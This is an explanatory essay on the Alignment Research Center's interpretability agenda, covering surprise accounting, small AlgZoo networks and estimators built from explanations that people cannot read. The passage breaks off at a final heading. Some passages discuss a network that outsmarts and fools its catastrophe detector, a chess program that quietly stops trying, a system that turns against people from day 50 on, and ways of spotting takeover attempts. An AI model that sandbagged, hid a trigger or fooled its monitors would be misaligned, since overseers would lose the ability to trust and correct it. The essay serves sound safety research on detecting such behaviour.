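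The program has to be fast as well as short. ARC gives the example of AlphaZero, a game-playing network trained without any human games. In principle, the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed determine everything about it. But to get the weights from this description, you would have to repeat the training. ARC suggests that the right advice might be a series of programs, each longer but faster than the one before.

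This changes the form of the reference-class problem but doesn't remove it. Nobody has to choose the distribution in advance, but if an explanation supplies one, the bits needed to describe it should count toward the total surprise, and the number of bits depends on the language used to describe it.

ARC also says that the idea probably doesn't work quite as stated, because of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Suppose a network begins by applying a one-way function to its weights, and the result controls everything it does afterward. Someone could try about a billion sets of random weights and keep one for which the result begins with 30 zeros. Those zeros are obvious structure in the result and might strongly affect the network's behavior. But the weights would still look random, and there would be no quick way to rebuild them from a shorter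 description. ARC suggests that you might want to compress the function's output instead of the weights.

ARC says that this part of its work contains many half-baked thoughts and that it doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this kind. Compressing the weights is therefore still a proposal for explaining trained networks, with no worked case to test it on. ARC would count good toy examples as a huge win and continued failure as a huge red flag.

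### Short descriptions for people to read

Interpretability researchers also use description length, usually to find features that people can understand. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites another network's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. This sparsity may let a person name each feature by looking at when it is active.

Using as few features as possible is not enough. With a million recorded sets of activations, a dictionary could have one feature for each recording. It would reproduce every recording exactly with a single feature, which takes about 20 bits to specify. But the dictionary would be as large as the data and would capture nothing that the recordings have in common. Counting the bits in the dictionary as well as the bits in each combination of features rules this out.

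This is ordinary minimum description length applied to the network's activations. A good dictionary can describe the activations briefly without explaining how the weights produced them or why the network behaves as it does. ARC has suggested that its explanations might use a similar model of the activations, but with parameters adjusted to minimize total surprise. By that measure, a feature that nobody could name would be as acceptable as one that matched a familiar concept.

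Parameter decomposition is closer to what ARC wants because it describes the weights. It splits them into components that add up to the original network, and looks for a split in which each component is simple and only a few are needed for any given input. Researchers can then study the components one at a time. To estimate the probability of a rare output, they would still have to calculate how often the components combine to produce it.

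## When an understanding counts as full

You can't judge from an explanation's total surprise alone whether to keep looking for a better one. ARC proposed a stopping point when it released AlgZoo in January 2026. By this standard, you have a full understanding of a network if your explanation's total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimization used to select the network.

Bits of optimization measure how selective the process that produced the network was. Keeping the best of 1,024 random networks takes 10 bits, because 2^10 = 1,024. You can measure training the same way, even though it doesn't choose among random networks. If only one random network in a trillion would do as well as the trained one, training supplied about 40 bits.

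### Why a match is a reason to stop

Suppose the selection took 40 bits and your explanation totals 40. A valid explanation totaling 30 bits would mean that the behavior arises by chance about a thousand times more often than 40 bits of selection would suggest. A search a thousand times smaller would probably have found an equally good network, so 10 bits of the selection were unnecessary. This can happen, but you would need a reason to suspect it. That is why ARC says that when the two numbers match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

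Hilton's circuit is the one case where the optimization is known exactly. Of the 45 bits that specify a circuit of that shape, his method set 21 at random (the 7 gates and 14 possible NOTs in the top half) and fixed the other 24. The mirror-pattern explanation takes 23 bits, so it meets the standard. It needs one bit fewer because it only requires the two wires entering the final gate to match, whereas his method left both without a NOT.

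The threshold depends on how somebody found the circuit, though. About 1 in 20 random circuits of this shape always output TRUE, so drawing circuits until one worked would take only about 4.3 bits of optimization. Many circuits found this way would work because of a single input, which makes the top half TRUE when it is TRUE and the bottom half TRUE when it is FALSE. This requires eight coin flips to come out right: one for the final gate, three for the gates along the input's path in each half, and one for the NOTs. Pointing this out therefore takes 8 bits. It is a complete proof, but it fails ARC's test because 8 is more than 4.3. The gap arises because the explanation describes only one of the ways the circuit could have succeeded, whereas the optimization figure also covers the others, such as a different one of the eight inputs playing this part. A gap of a few bits presumably shouldn't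 count against an explanation.

For trained networks, the only firm upper limit on the bits of optimization is the number of bits used to store the weights. A network with 10 parameters of 32 bits each has 2^320 possible settings, so choosing one takes at most 320 bits. An explanation that scores 400 bits therefore can't be a full understanding, but one that scores 40 isn't necessarily full either, because training may have fixed far fewer than 320 bits.

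### Six regions

ARC's best example of full understanding is the 10-parameter network, called M2,2 because it has two neurons and takes two numbers as input. The task for this family of networks is to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. With only two numbers, that is the position of the smaller one.

The network reads one number at a time. After a harmless rescaling, the first neuron receives each number unchanged, and the second receives it with the sign flipped. Suppose the first number, x₀, is positive, so only the first neuron is active. When the second number, x₁, arrives, the first neuron becomes x₁ − 0.8x₀ and the second becomes 1.2x₀ − x₁, with negative results replaced by zero. (The weights 0.8 and 1.2 are made up, but they are on the same sides of 1 as the trained ones.) The score is the second neuron minus the first, and if it is positive, the network picks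 x₁ as the smaller number.

| Second number | Active neurons | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 0.8x₀ | Second | 1.2x₀ − x₁ |
| Between 0.8x₀ and 1.2x₀ | Both | 2x₀ − 2x₁ |
| Above 1.2x₀ | First | 0.8x₀ − x₁ |

The score is always positive in the top row and always negative in the bottom row, which is correct in both cases. In the middle row, the score changes sign exactly where the two numbers are equal, but only because its two coefficients are equal in size. If the 1.2 were 1.3, the score there would be 2.1x₀ − 2x₁, and the network would give the wrong answer whenever x₁ was larger than x₀ by less than 5%. Negative values of x₀ give three more regions of the same kind, which use two other weights.

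In the trained network, the coefficients in both middle regions are equal to within about 1 part in 2^11, or 2,048. The network therefore fails only in two thin wedges next to the line where the inputs are equal. Each wedge spans about 1/4,096 radians, so together they span about 1/2,048. The inputs come from a bell curve that is the same in every direction, so the error rate is the wedges' share of the full circle, which is 1 in 2π × 2,048, or about 1 in 13,000. This agrees with the error rate that ARC measured.

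The estimate is nearly exact, so almost no surprise remains, and the total is only the roughly 40 bits (14 + 4 + 22) that ARC counts for the explanation.

The 4 bits for finding the larger coefficient in each of the four outer regions count facts already included in the first 14 bits, where ARC checked which weights were larger than 1. The top row of the table depends on whether 1.2 is more than 1, and the bottom row on whether 0.8 is less than 1. Under Hilton's rule about redundancy, the total should be 36.

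The four output weights affect the score only through two combinations, and each combination has to be positive, so two of the four sign checks are unnecessary. Dropping them, and saving one bit because the two neurons are interchangeable, lowers the total to about 33 bits. The explanation still predicts the same error rate.

### Matching a number nobody has measured

ARC says its explanation's total of 40 bits "plausibly matches" the bits of optimization, because training probably had to push the coefficients in the middle regions together. That is a sensible guess, but ARC doesn't measure the optimization separately. It infers what training must have achieved from the features in that same explanation, so the two would still match if the explanation's total fell to 33 bits, because the inferred optimization would fall too.

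For a network this small, someone could check directly by drawing random sets of 10 weights and counting how many do as well as the trained network. At 33 bits, about one in 8.6 billion would succeed, and at 40 bits, about one in 1.1 trillion. This would take a lot of computation, but not an absurd amount, because the six-region formula gives the error rate for most promising draws in a few steps. The result would still depend on the distribution of the random weights.

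Larger networks need a shortcut. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) estimates the local volume, which is the share of the space of possible weights that lies near a trained network and behaves similarly. If that share is a billionth, a random draw has a one-in-a-billion chance of landing there, which corresponds to about 30 bits. The fast estimator the paper starts from often gives only a lower bound on the volume, and therefore an upper bound on the bits. Scherlis and Belrose tighten it with gradient information that the optimizer already has. The number of bits increases during language model training, as you would expect if training is selecting ever more narrowly.

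Local volume seems a fairer standard for an explanation than the share of all networks that succeed. An explanation of one particular network doesn't cover networks that produce the same behavior in a different way, and local volume leaves those out too.

*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves another upper bound on a description length for a network's trained parameters, based on how quickly the network learns. Suppose two people train identical copies of a network on the same examples, but only one of them knows the right answers. That person sends the other each answer in a code based on the network's current prediction, so answers that the network predicts badly take more bits. The upper bound is the total number of bits sent minus the number the finished network would have needed for the same answers, a difference called the prequential regret.

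This can't settle the case of M2,2 either, because the paper measures description length relative to the networks that the same training method tends to produce. Near-equal coefficients may be normal among those networks, so a fair comparison with ARC's 40 bits would have to use the same reference class for both numbers.

### Using symmetry to avoid checks

The next network, M4,3, has four neurons, reads three numbers and picks the right one 98.5% of the time. It has 32 parameters, about three times as many as M2,2, but it can have up to 110 regions, compared with six. The first number can be positive or negative, which gives two cases. The four neurons can divide each case into up to five regions when the second number arrives, and each of those into up to 11 when the third arrives. Checking each region in M2,2 took a little over 4 bits on average. At that rate, 110 regions would take nearly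 480 bits, or 12 times ARC's total for M2,2.

ARC therefore uses approximate symmetries in the weights, which let one check cover several regions. In M2,2, for example, changing the signs of both inputs swaps the roles of the two neurons. If the weights of the two neurons also matched, the three regions with negative x₀ would be mirror images of the other three, and you could skip them. But confirming the symmetry takes three near-equalities and saves only one near-equality and a handful of yes-or-no checks, so it isn't worth using in M2,2. With 110 regions, a single symmetry could remove about half the checks, which can be far more than it adds. The task for M4,3 also has a symmetry of this kind, since the middle one of three numbers is still the middle one if you change all their signs.

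However, the symmetries are only approximate. Treating two slightly different weights as equal saves some checks, but it moves the estimate away from the true accuracy, which adds to the remaining surprise. ARC produced two estimates for M4,3 that exploit different symmetries and need different amounts of computation.

ARC says it "more-or-less" fully understands M4,3 but that this is "less clear" than for M2,2. The claim is hard to check because ARC's AlgZoo post doesn't give a bit total for M4,3 or estimate the bits of optimization. ARC has some evidence that it knows how the network works, because it used its analysis to build a version by hand that is right 99.99% of the time. This version shows how a network of this kind can succeed, but a full understanding of the trained network also has to account for its mistakes, which occur about once in every 67 attempts. For the 432-parameter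 network M16,10, ARC claims only a partial understanding.

### Memorized facts

A network that has memorized facts is a harder case, because there may be no pattern to find. ARC would then settle for a lookup table. But another explanation may score lower than the table, depending on how the network stores the facts, which can differ between networks that give the same answers.

Suppose two networks both answer 1,024 yes-or-no questions correctly. A simple rule gives the right answer to all but 32 of them. The first network uses the rule and a list of the 32 exceptions. The second has a separate slot for each answer, and before training each slot was equally likely to end up as yes or no.

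For the first network, suppose finding the rule in the weights takes 20 bits. There are about 2^202 ways to choose 32 exceptions from 1,024 questions, so the exceptions take another 202 bits. The total is 222 bits, far below the 1,024 of a lookup table. If training selected only the rule and the exceptions, the optimization was also 222 bits, so the lookup table isn't a full understanding.

The second network's answers follow the same rule, but noticing this doesn't reduce the number of bits needed to explain them. Each of the 1,024 slots had to be set correctly on its own, so the probability that they would all agree with the rule and its exceptions was 1 in 2^1,024. The lookup table takes 1,024 bits, training supplied 1,024 bits of optimization, and no explanation of this network takes fewer bits. If the rule works as often on new questions, the first network would be right about 97% of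 the time, while the second would do no better than chance.

The standard gives sensible results so far, but an empty explanation of the second network also meets the threshold, because it scores the same 1,024 bits as the lookup table. By ARC's definition, someone who has never looked at the network and estimates its accuracy at 50% fully understands it, even though its actual accuracy is 100%.

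### Too many regions to check

M2,2 has so few regions that checking each one was good enough. ARC wouldn't accept this approach for much deeper networks because, it says, the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. The checks would then produce far more bits of surprise than the weights contain.

*On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) quotes a formula that shows how quickly this can happen. The formula gives a lower bound on the maximum number of regions across all choices of weights. For a network with two inputs and 16 neurons in each hidden layer, each extra layer multiplies this bound by eight but adds only 272 parameters.

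| Hidden layers | Regions the network can have | Bits in the weights, at 32 per parameter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1,096 | 10,784 |
| 3 | 8,768 | 19,488 |
| 4 | 70,144 | 28,192 |
| 10 | 18.4 billion | 80,416 |

Even at one bit per region, the checks would outgrow the weights at four layers.

Real networks seem to have far fewer regions than this. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) proves that, before training, the average number of regions crossed by a straight line through the input space grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) finds that the number of regions typically stays far below its theoretical maximum throughout training, even when the task is to memorize data. Exponential growth with depth is therefore possible, but ARC states it too generally.

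ARC's conclusion still holds, because the number of inputs also matters. Even a single layer of 160 neurons reading 10 numbers can divide the possible inputs into about 2.4 × 10^15 regions, and its weights take only about 61,000 bits. In AlgZoo's second-largest-number family, a longer list means both more steps of calculation and more inputs.

It is still odd that an explanation can have more surprise than the weights have bits. The weights determine everything about every region. If you wrote them all down, at 32 bits each, every later result would follow from them, so the total surprise could never exceed the bits in the weights. ARC gets a larger number by counting surprise each time a calculation has a surprising result, even if somebody with more time could have deduced that result from earlier ones. The 4 extra bits for M2,2 came from counting this way. A line of algebra was enough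 to remove them, but nobody has the equivalent algebra for a deep network.

Checking every region fails the standard on either count. Writing down all the weights takes as many bits as the optimization could have supplied, so it counts as a full understanding only if training fixed every bit of every weight. Training starts from random weights, and many of their digits probably make no difference to the behavior.

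### Whether checking is understanding

ARC calls its analysis of M2,2 "pretty 'brute force'", so people might reasonably ask whether going through the cases one by one can count as understanding. Philosophers of science have debated a similar question for decades.

The best case for ARC's position rests on Michael Friedman's 1974 argument that science helps us understand the world by reducing the number of independent facts we have to accept without explanation. For example, the theory that gases consist of moving molecules replaced several separate laws about gases with one account. Surprise accounting quantifies this idea, since every bit in the total is something you have to accept as a coincidence. When the total matches the optimization, no further reduction is likely. If a critic still asks why the second memorizing network outputs yes for question 417, the only reason is that training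 set that slot to yes.

On the other side, James Woodward holds that an explanation should show what would have happened if things had been different. A case-by-case analysis can do this. The analysis of M2,2 shows which weights move the line between right and wrong answers, and ARC used it to build a version with no errors by setting every weight to +1 or −1. The lookup table also meets Woodward's standard, though trivially, because it shows that changing slot 417 would change answer 417. The empty explanation doesn't meet it, although its score is just as good.

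An empty explanation can meet the threshold even when there is plenty of structure to find. One example is a larger version of Hilton's circuit that still has eight inputs but uses each of them 16 times in each half. The mirror pattern now fixes 383 bits and completely explains why the circuit always outputs TRUE. Yet an empty explanation scores only 256 bits, well under the threshold and better than the proof. Noticing just the three layers of gates nearest the final OR would lower the total to about 66 bits, but each TRUE would still look like luck. A total far below the bits of optimization may therefore show only that the designer fixed more than the behavior needed.

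ARC's 2024 wording avoids some of this because it compares the total with the optimization applied to produce *the phenomenon*, which in this circuit is less than the optimization used to choose the whole design. But it doesn't help with the memorizing network, where all the optimization went into the answers.

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano describes understanding differently. He says that people have eventually "understood" nearly every surprising result of a computation, meaning that their mechanistic analysis roughly agrees with what happens when they run it. An estimate of 50% for a network that is always right fails that test. Treating a hash function's output as random can pass, because it correctly predicts how often each value appears. Agreement alone would be too weak a requirement, since running the circuit on all 256 inputs would satisfy it perfectly. Counting bits helps rule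 that out, as long as an explanation also has to get the answer right.

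## Explanations that an algorithm reads and people do not

A computer could count an explanation's bits and check its answer without anybody reading the explanation, and ARC's plan depends on this. In ARC's *Competing with sampling*, Neyman writes that almost all other interpretability research seeks a partial understanding that people can share, while ARC seeks a full understanding that an algorithm can use.

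### What the estimator works from

ARC's estimator takes the network's weights, an explanation, and a tolerance that sets how accurate the estimate must be and how long the estimator may run. It returns an estimate of a number, such as the network's average output. The explanation supplies structure that the estimator would otherwise miss.

ARC gives the example of the circuit (*a* AND *b*) AND (*b* AND *c*). An estimator that treats the inputs to every gate as independent assigns each inner AND a probability of 1/4, so it estimates that the circuit outputs TRUE 1/16 of the time. The right answer is 1/8, because the output is TRUE exactly when all three inputs are. The explanation only has to state that both inner gates use *b*.

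Another circuit has 100 inputs and outputs TRUE 49% of the time, although a simple estimate gives 50%. Only the first ten inputs matter. They have 1,024 combinations, and about 502 of these give TRUE. The explanation is that the other 90 inputs make no difference. It doesn't include the 49%, which is an accident with no structure behind it. The estimator computes that figure by running the circuit on all 1,024 combinations.

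Anyone can read these two explanations. ARC's work on networks with one very wide hidden layer gives a better example of an illegible one. ARC approximates the network's output, before the final activation function, by a long polynomial in the inputs. The explanation is a list of the polynomial's coefficients. With 100 inputs, there are 100 coefficients for single inputs, 10,000 for pairs and a million for triples. The estimator combines them to work out the output's mean, its variance and finer details of its distribution. You could look up any coefficient, but you probably wouldn't learn much from it. In 2025, ARC could supply the coefficients but had only a partial method for combining them.

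Explanations of large networks would be much longer. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, criticized its plans in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (Matolcsi, 2025). Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC hopes for a single explanation with roughly a trillion parameters for a network with a trillion parameters. A person reading one parameter per second would need nearly 32,000 years to finish it.

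### The case against legibility

Neyman's argument that nobody needs to read such an explanation comes down to four steps:

1. Trained networks contain structure that is too complex for people to understand in full.
2. The important safety questions can be posed as quantities, such as the probability of a catastrophe.
3. An algorithm can turn a description of the structure into those quantities.
4. So people don't need to be able to read the description.

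Neyman presents the claim about complexity as ARC's belief, not something it has shown. ARC's trouble with a 432-parameter network is some evidence for it. Matolcsi's reason is more practical. ARC wants a method that works at any scale, so the method can't depend on people understanding everything in the model. This is easier to accept, since nobody could read a trillion lines of explanation, even if each line were simple. But it only rules out a complete explanation that people can read. To catch the system that turns against people from day 50 on, a person would only need to find the date check.

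You can pose a safety question as a quantity by using one neural network as the detector and another to generate plausible inputs from random numbers. How often the detector fires is then a purely mathematical question. In the comments on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, one participant objects that this "just passes the buck", because the network that generates the inputs has to learn from real data, and someone then has to explain that network too.

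The detector is a bigger problem. Matolcsi says one idea ARC considered was to give a weaker but trusted model a very long time to examine each action of the stronger one. He points out that this assumes the trusted model would still be trustworthy after a long discussion among many copies of itself. Neyman concedes that a network smarter than its detector could find ways to fool it. If the network always succeeded, even a perfect estimator would estimate the probability of a detected catastrophe as zero, however often real catastrophes happened.

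*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes ARC's general requirement as a mathematically well-defined function, however slow, that scores a model's outputs or states of the world by how good they are. The ARC researcher who wrote it considers this the most neglected part of the agenda. The claim that safety questions can be posed as quantities is therefore reasonable for narrow questions, such as whether a system used data without permission, but is still a hope for broad ones.

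The small circuits show that an algorithm can turn structure into a number, but ARC does not fully understand any non-trivial case for trained networks. Cryptography also gives a reason why the estimator needs an explanation. According to ARC, most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no feasible algorithm could learn anything from the code beyond the program's outputs for given inputs. If a network's weights were like that, an algorithm could read them no better than a person could. ARC therefore wants to record structure as training adds it.

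Even if every step holds, the conclusion covers only questions that somebody has asked.

### A chess program that stops trying

A reader of *Returning to ARC* asked what an explanation of a chess program such as Leela Chess Zero would look like, and doubted that anyone could find the rules of chess in it. Christiano replied that the explanation should let you estimate how often the program beats a given opponent from a given position, using less computation than playing out the games. If the opponent is also a neural network, the estimator needs an explanation of both. You could extract the rules of chess only if you had a precise question that they answered, and you definitely couldn't use the explanation to teach them to a person. Christiano expects explaining a chess network to be as hard as explaining a language model, so this describes what ARC is aiming for.

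The reader then asked how you would recognize that a program had decided not to play well. Christiano answered that you would never learn this directly, because "the word 'trying' will never appear in any outputs from this system". But if you asked how likely the program was to win a particular game, the estimate would be lower when it wasn't trying, because the explanation has to capture whatever makes trying improve the program's chances.

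Suppose the program normally wins 90% of its games, but in one kind of position it stops trying and wins only 40%. If you ask about one of those positions, the estimator returns 40%. You can't tell from that number whether the program has stopped trying or is in a bad position. To find out, you would have to ask another question, such as how often an equally strong program would win from there. And if you never thought to ask about those positions, you might not find the problem. If they come up once in a million games, the overall win rate falls only from 90% to 89.99995%.

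Someone reading a legible explanation might discover the part that makes the program stop trying, even if they never suspected it existed. With an estimator, people don't make such discoveries unless they look for them. A computer can partly make up for this by searching for positions where the estimate is unexpectedly low. Christiano also expects explanations to help find some of the program's weaknesses, by identifying assumptions its good play depends on and then violating them. But both kinds of search can only find problems that affect a quantity someone has already defined.

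An explanation that people can't read also gives them no reasons to weigh. In ARC's illustration with 20 features, the estimate of 10^−40 depended entirely on the features being independent. Only someone who could read the explanation would see this and know to ask how carefully anyone had looked for connections between the features. The estimator could also list its assumptions, but for a network with a trillion parameters, that list might be unreadable too.

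Christiano would look for takeover attempts in the same way. You would estimate the chance that something would look horribly wrong if you investigated an incident, without ever learning that "the model is trying to take over". He expects this chance to spike when a takeover attempt begins. It wouldn't spike if the system could take over in a way that your investigation would miss. You could then ask what you would find if you shut down all the AI systems at the most damning moment and carried out a big investigation. He thinks being able to answer questions like this would get ARC most of what it wants, though he says it would still be "far from bulletproof".

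### Someone has to choose the question

Another reader of *Returning to ARC* objected that the hardest part comes before any estimate, when someone has to decide which differences between computations matter to people. The weights determine what a network computes, but not which of those differences matter. In this reader's view, alignment is a relation between a system, the people it serves, what they meant, and what happens as a result. Carrying out an instruction literally can be helpful in one setting and negligent in another. To judge whether an employee acted as a manager intended, you need to know the purpose of the request, whether the manager was mistaken, how other people were affected, and whether the employee could have asked for clarification.

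The reader accepts that explanations could give strong assurance about narrower properties, such as whether a system took an irreversible action without confirmation. The objection is that making a question precise often leaves out the parts people care about most.

Legible explanations would have this problem too, since a person who understood every step of a network's calculation would still have to decide what counts as manipulation. But that person could decide after seeing what the network does. With an estimator, someone has to define manipulation in advance, precisely enough for a computer to apply, and any mistake in the definition carries over into the estimate.

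A third reader put a similar worry in engineering terms. Verification checks whether a thing works as specified, and validation checks whether it is the right thing. A mechanism that reliably detects whatever is labeled "diamond" in the training data might be detecting diamonds, pictures of diamonds, or the habits of whoever labeled the data. ARC often uses the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault with cameras. The probability that the cameras show a diamond is easy to define, but the owner wants to know whether the diamond is there.

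Christiano described the work toward this algorithm in stages. ARC is currently explaining computations, where the question has an exact meaning. The next stage is explaining things people can observe, such as camera images, which he says are still straightforward to define. The hard part is referring to something like the diamond itself, perhaps as whatever causes the usual pattern of observations. He has some ideas about why that should work, but calls them "far from a complete story".

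ARC hopes to eventually flag cases where a good result has an unusual cause, such as when the cameras show a diamond because someone has tampered with them. The ARC researcher says that nobody has managed to turn this into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that work on it is mostly on hold.

### Explanations that contain the answer

An explanation that nobody reads could simply contain the answer. ARC's first version of the matching sampling principle allowed this even if nobody could have found the answer in practice, because it only required a suitable explanation to exist.

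ARC's remedy, a randomly chosen context, works because the explanation must be written before the context is chosen. For a chess program, the context could be the position on the board, and the question would be how often the program wins from there against an opponent that makes some of its moves at random. Suppose 40 bits specify the position, which allows about 1.1 trillion positions. If the network has a million 32-bit parameters, an explanation of the same size has 32 million bits. At 10 bits per answer, it could store the answers for 3.2 million positions, or about one in every 340,000. For the rest, it needs something that works across positions, presumably structure.

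Neyman explains that accuracy on every context, rather than on average, would be too much to ask. The context could be a computer program, which the network then runs on random inputs. The explanation is fixed before anyone chooses the context, so it can't contain any information about that program. The estimator would therefore have to predict what any program does without help from the explanation.

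A randomly chosen question is a good way to catch a stored answer, but people don't choose safety questions at random. Christiano allows for this in his 2026 reply to Matolcsi. He says that if you choose a very specific question that takes *n* bits to state, you may need another *n* bits of advice on top of the general explanation. One reason is that with *n* bits you can choose among 2^n questions, including the one where the network's behavior happens to be furthest from what its structure suggests.

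The extra allowance brings back the original problem, that the advice can contain the answer. A catastrophe detector that takes a million bits to write down could come with a million bits of extra advice, and stating the probability of a catastrophe takes only a few dozen bits, so the length limit can't keep out the answer people care about most. Storing a surprising answer gains nothing in surprise accounting, but under the matching sampling principle, only the requirement that the estimate be mechanistic rules it out.

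The published summary of Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* describes the matching sampling principle as offering a formal definition for mechanistic interpretability. The definition is not fully formal yet, because it relies on the undefined word "mechanistic", but Neyman says that ARC's researchers have strong enough opinions about what counts as mechanistic for the principle to guide their work. Those opinions may be enough for colleagues who trust each other, but they are less useful to an outsider who has to decide whether an explanation with a trillion parameters is honest.

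### Used, scored or verified

Given an explanation that people can't read, a machine might calculate an estimate from it, score it, or verify that its claims about the network are true. A machine that can do one of these can't necessarily do the others.

An algorithm can use a false explanation. If ARC's 20 features always switched on together but the explanation stated that they were independent, the estimator would still run and would return a wrong estimate of 10^−40.

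A computer can add up the bits in a score, but someone first has to choose a reference class and decide which findings count as new. ARC's total for its 10-parameter network included 4 bits for facts it had already counted. A person could spot this double counting because the explanation was short enough to read.

A computer can verify a formal proof by checking each step, but this kind of verification doesn't seem to have been one of ARC's main goals. *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, which sets out an earlier ARC plan, lists three challenges: defining explanations formally, finding sufficiently specific ones, and checking whether a particular instance of a behavior happens because of a particular explanation. None of these involves checking that the explanation itself is true.

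In *Competing with sampling*, Neyman argues that the estimator doesn't need to verify its explanation, at least when another algorithm builds it during training. His main example is a network selected for being unlucky.

For example, suppose a network's parameters take 100 bits, so there are 2^100 possible networks. Suppose also that each behaves like a different random function, outputting 0 or 1 with equal probability on each of 2^20 inputs (about a million). Almost all of these networks output 1 on very close to half their inputs, typically within 0.1 percentage points. If someone searches all 2^100 and keeps the one furthest from half, it will be about 11.5 standard deviations away, so it might output 1 on 50.56% of its inputs.

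No structure in this network explains the extra 0.56 points. An explanation that correctly describes the network as a random function leads to an estimate of 50%. Running the network on a few thousand inputs hardly improves that estimate, because a mechanistic estimator still guesses 50% for all the other inputs. Random sampling does better after about 7,900 runs, so the mechanistic estimator fails to match sampling even though nobody has overlooked any structure.

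ARC's solution is to let the explanation include a statement that the network is unlucky, and by how much. An algorithm that tracked the search would have this information, but it couldn't give a short proof that could be checked using only the finished network, so the estimator has to accept the statement unchecked.

If the explanation had to be verifiable, it couldn't include that statement, and the estimator would need more time. ARC says the time would grow by a factor proportional to the size of the parameters. In the example, trying every input would take 133 times as many runs as sampling needed, a factor close to the number of bits in the parameters, which is 100. For a network with billions of parameters, the factor would be in the billions, which ARC doesn't expect to be feasible.

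Stating how unlucky the network is comes very close to stating the answer. Neyman acknowledges some tension with his earlier position that explanations should describe only structure and leave out randomness. His refined rule is that an explanation should leave out accidental randomness but include randomness that exists because of how training selected the network. Surprise accounting also gives a sensible result here. A deviation this large has a probability of about 1 in 2^100, so stating it adds about 100 bits, which matches the amount of optimization the search supplied.

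Neyman's other reason is that ARC wants its estimates to be accurate on average over the randomness of training. If someone proves this for a particular method of building explanations, the proof covers whatever the method produces, so nobody has to check each explanation separately. Neyman says it is "very loosely correct" to think of this as training a second model that is known to be honest. We would know this from how the model was built.

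That is a good argument if you built the explanation yourself, but it doesn't help a regulator who receives a finished network and an explanation from the company that trained it. The company could include a false claim of independence, and neither the regulator nor the estimator would detect it. To rely on the estimate, the regulator would have to watch the training or repeat it.

Some kinds of explanation would allow a partial check. In ARC's compression proposal, checking that the program rebuilds the network would catch an explanation of a different network. But the estimate also depends on the program being impossible to compress further, and the proposal doesn't include a check for that.

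## What circuit analysis yields when a number is demanded

ARC's unreadable explanations would be unnecessary if people could work out a network's circuit and get a probability from it. Researchers have studied two small networks closely enough to test this. In both, they found a clear account of how the network gets the right answer, but they couldn't tell from it how often the network is wrong.

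### Running maxima in 432 parameters

M16,10, the AlgZoo network that ARC only partly understands, reads ten numbers one at a time and outputs the position of the second-largest. Its 16 neurons update after each number. It is right 95.3% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing.

ARC looked for small groups of neurons that receive almost no input from the rest of the network, such as neurons 2 and 4. When a new number arrives, neuron 2 becomes the sum of the two neurons' old values, and neuron 4 becomes the new number minus that sum, or zero if the result is negative. Their values therefore always add up to the largest number so far, or to zero if every number so far is negative.

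Three more neurons build on this pair. Neuron 7 is the gap between the newest number and the largest so far. Neuron 6 is the same gap when you leave out the second-newest number, and neuron 1 is the gap when you leave out the third-newest. These descriptions are approximate, but with the weights rounded to whole numbers, a list that begins 2, 5, 3, 1 produces these activations:

| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 7 | Neuron 6 | Neuron 1 |
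| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

After the fourth number, neuron 7 is 4, the gap between the 1 and the largest number. Neuron 6 leaves out the 3, which doesn't change the gap, so it is also 4. Neuron 1 leaves out the 5, which shrinks the gap to 2. So 5 is the largest number, and the second-largest is 1 + 2 = 3. In general, leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest.

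ARC used this idea to build a network by hand. It has 22 neurons, calculates all ten of these leave-one-out maxima, and is right 99% of the time. It may fail when the second-largest number is negative, because neurons of this kind can't represent a maximum below zero. That happens when fewer than two of the ten numbers are positive, which for draws from a bell curve has a probability of 11 in 1,024, or about 1.1%. ARC doesn't say what causes the errors, but if this is the cause, the readable account does yield an error rate for the handmade network.

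Circuit analysis doesn't yield a number for the trained network, which makes nearly five times as many mistakes as the handmade one. ARC gives three reasons. First, the neurons it explained were the easy ones, with few connections that matter, while most of the other 11 have many. Second, ARC hasn't matched most of the trained network's neurons to neurons in the handmade one. Third, its descriptions are approximations, and it hasn't worked out the size of their errors, which grow as neurons build on one another.

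ARC has challenged other researchers to estimate M16,10's accuracy mechanistically, as precisely as random sampling does with the same compute. A single estimate could be close by luck, so ARC suggests averaging the squared error over many copies of the network with noise added to their weights. The target is modest. Running the network 1,000 times takes about 2.9 million multiplications, or 2,900 per run, and gives the accuracy with a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. ARC would still consider matching this mechanistically a major breakthrough.

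### Readers' attempts

In the comments on ARC's post, one reader reported that neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 closely follow a formula based on the largest number so far, the second-largest so far, and how long ago the largest arrived. The formula accounts for 99.2% of the variation in the activations, though closer to 95% for some subsets. The reader called this far from a complete explanation, because they only partly knew how the weights produce the pattern and hadn't looked at much of the network.

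Another reader, Martin Keane, found that disabling almost any part of the network badly hurts its accuracy. He also reported that the network's accuracy rises to 100% if you set every number except the two largest to zero. If he is right, the mistakes come from interference by the other eight numbers. An account of how the network compares the two largest could then be correct in every detail without explaining the 4.7% error rate, because it would describe a network that never makes a mistake.

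Keane then described the network's state as moving along a spiral, with the angle recording a number's position and a smaller adjustment depending on whether the largest or the second-largest number came first. Someone replied by asking whether he could turn this into an estimate of the accuracy, which would mean deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them in runs. Keane said he was getting close and posted code that, given which neurons are active, combines several steps of the network into one linear calculation. But he wasn't sure he had followed the brief, and he didn't report an estimate.

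These are forum comments, and nobody appears to have checked them independently. As far as the public discussion shows, ARC's challenge is still unmet.

### Picking the largest of four

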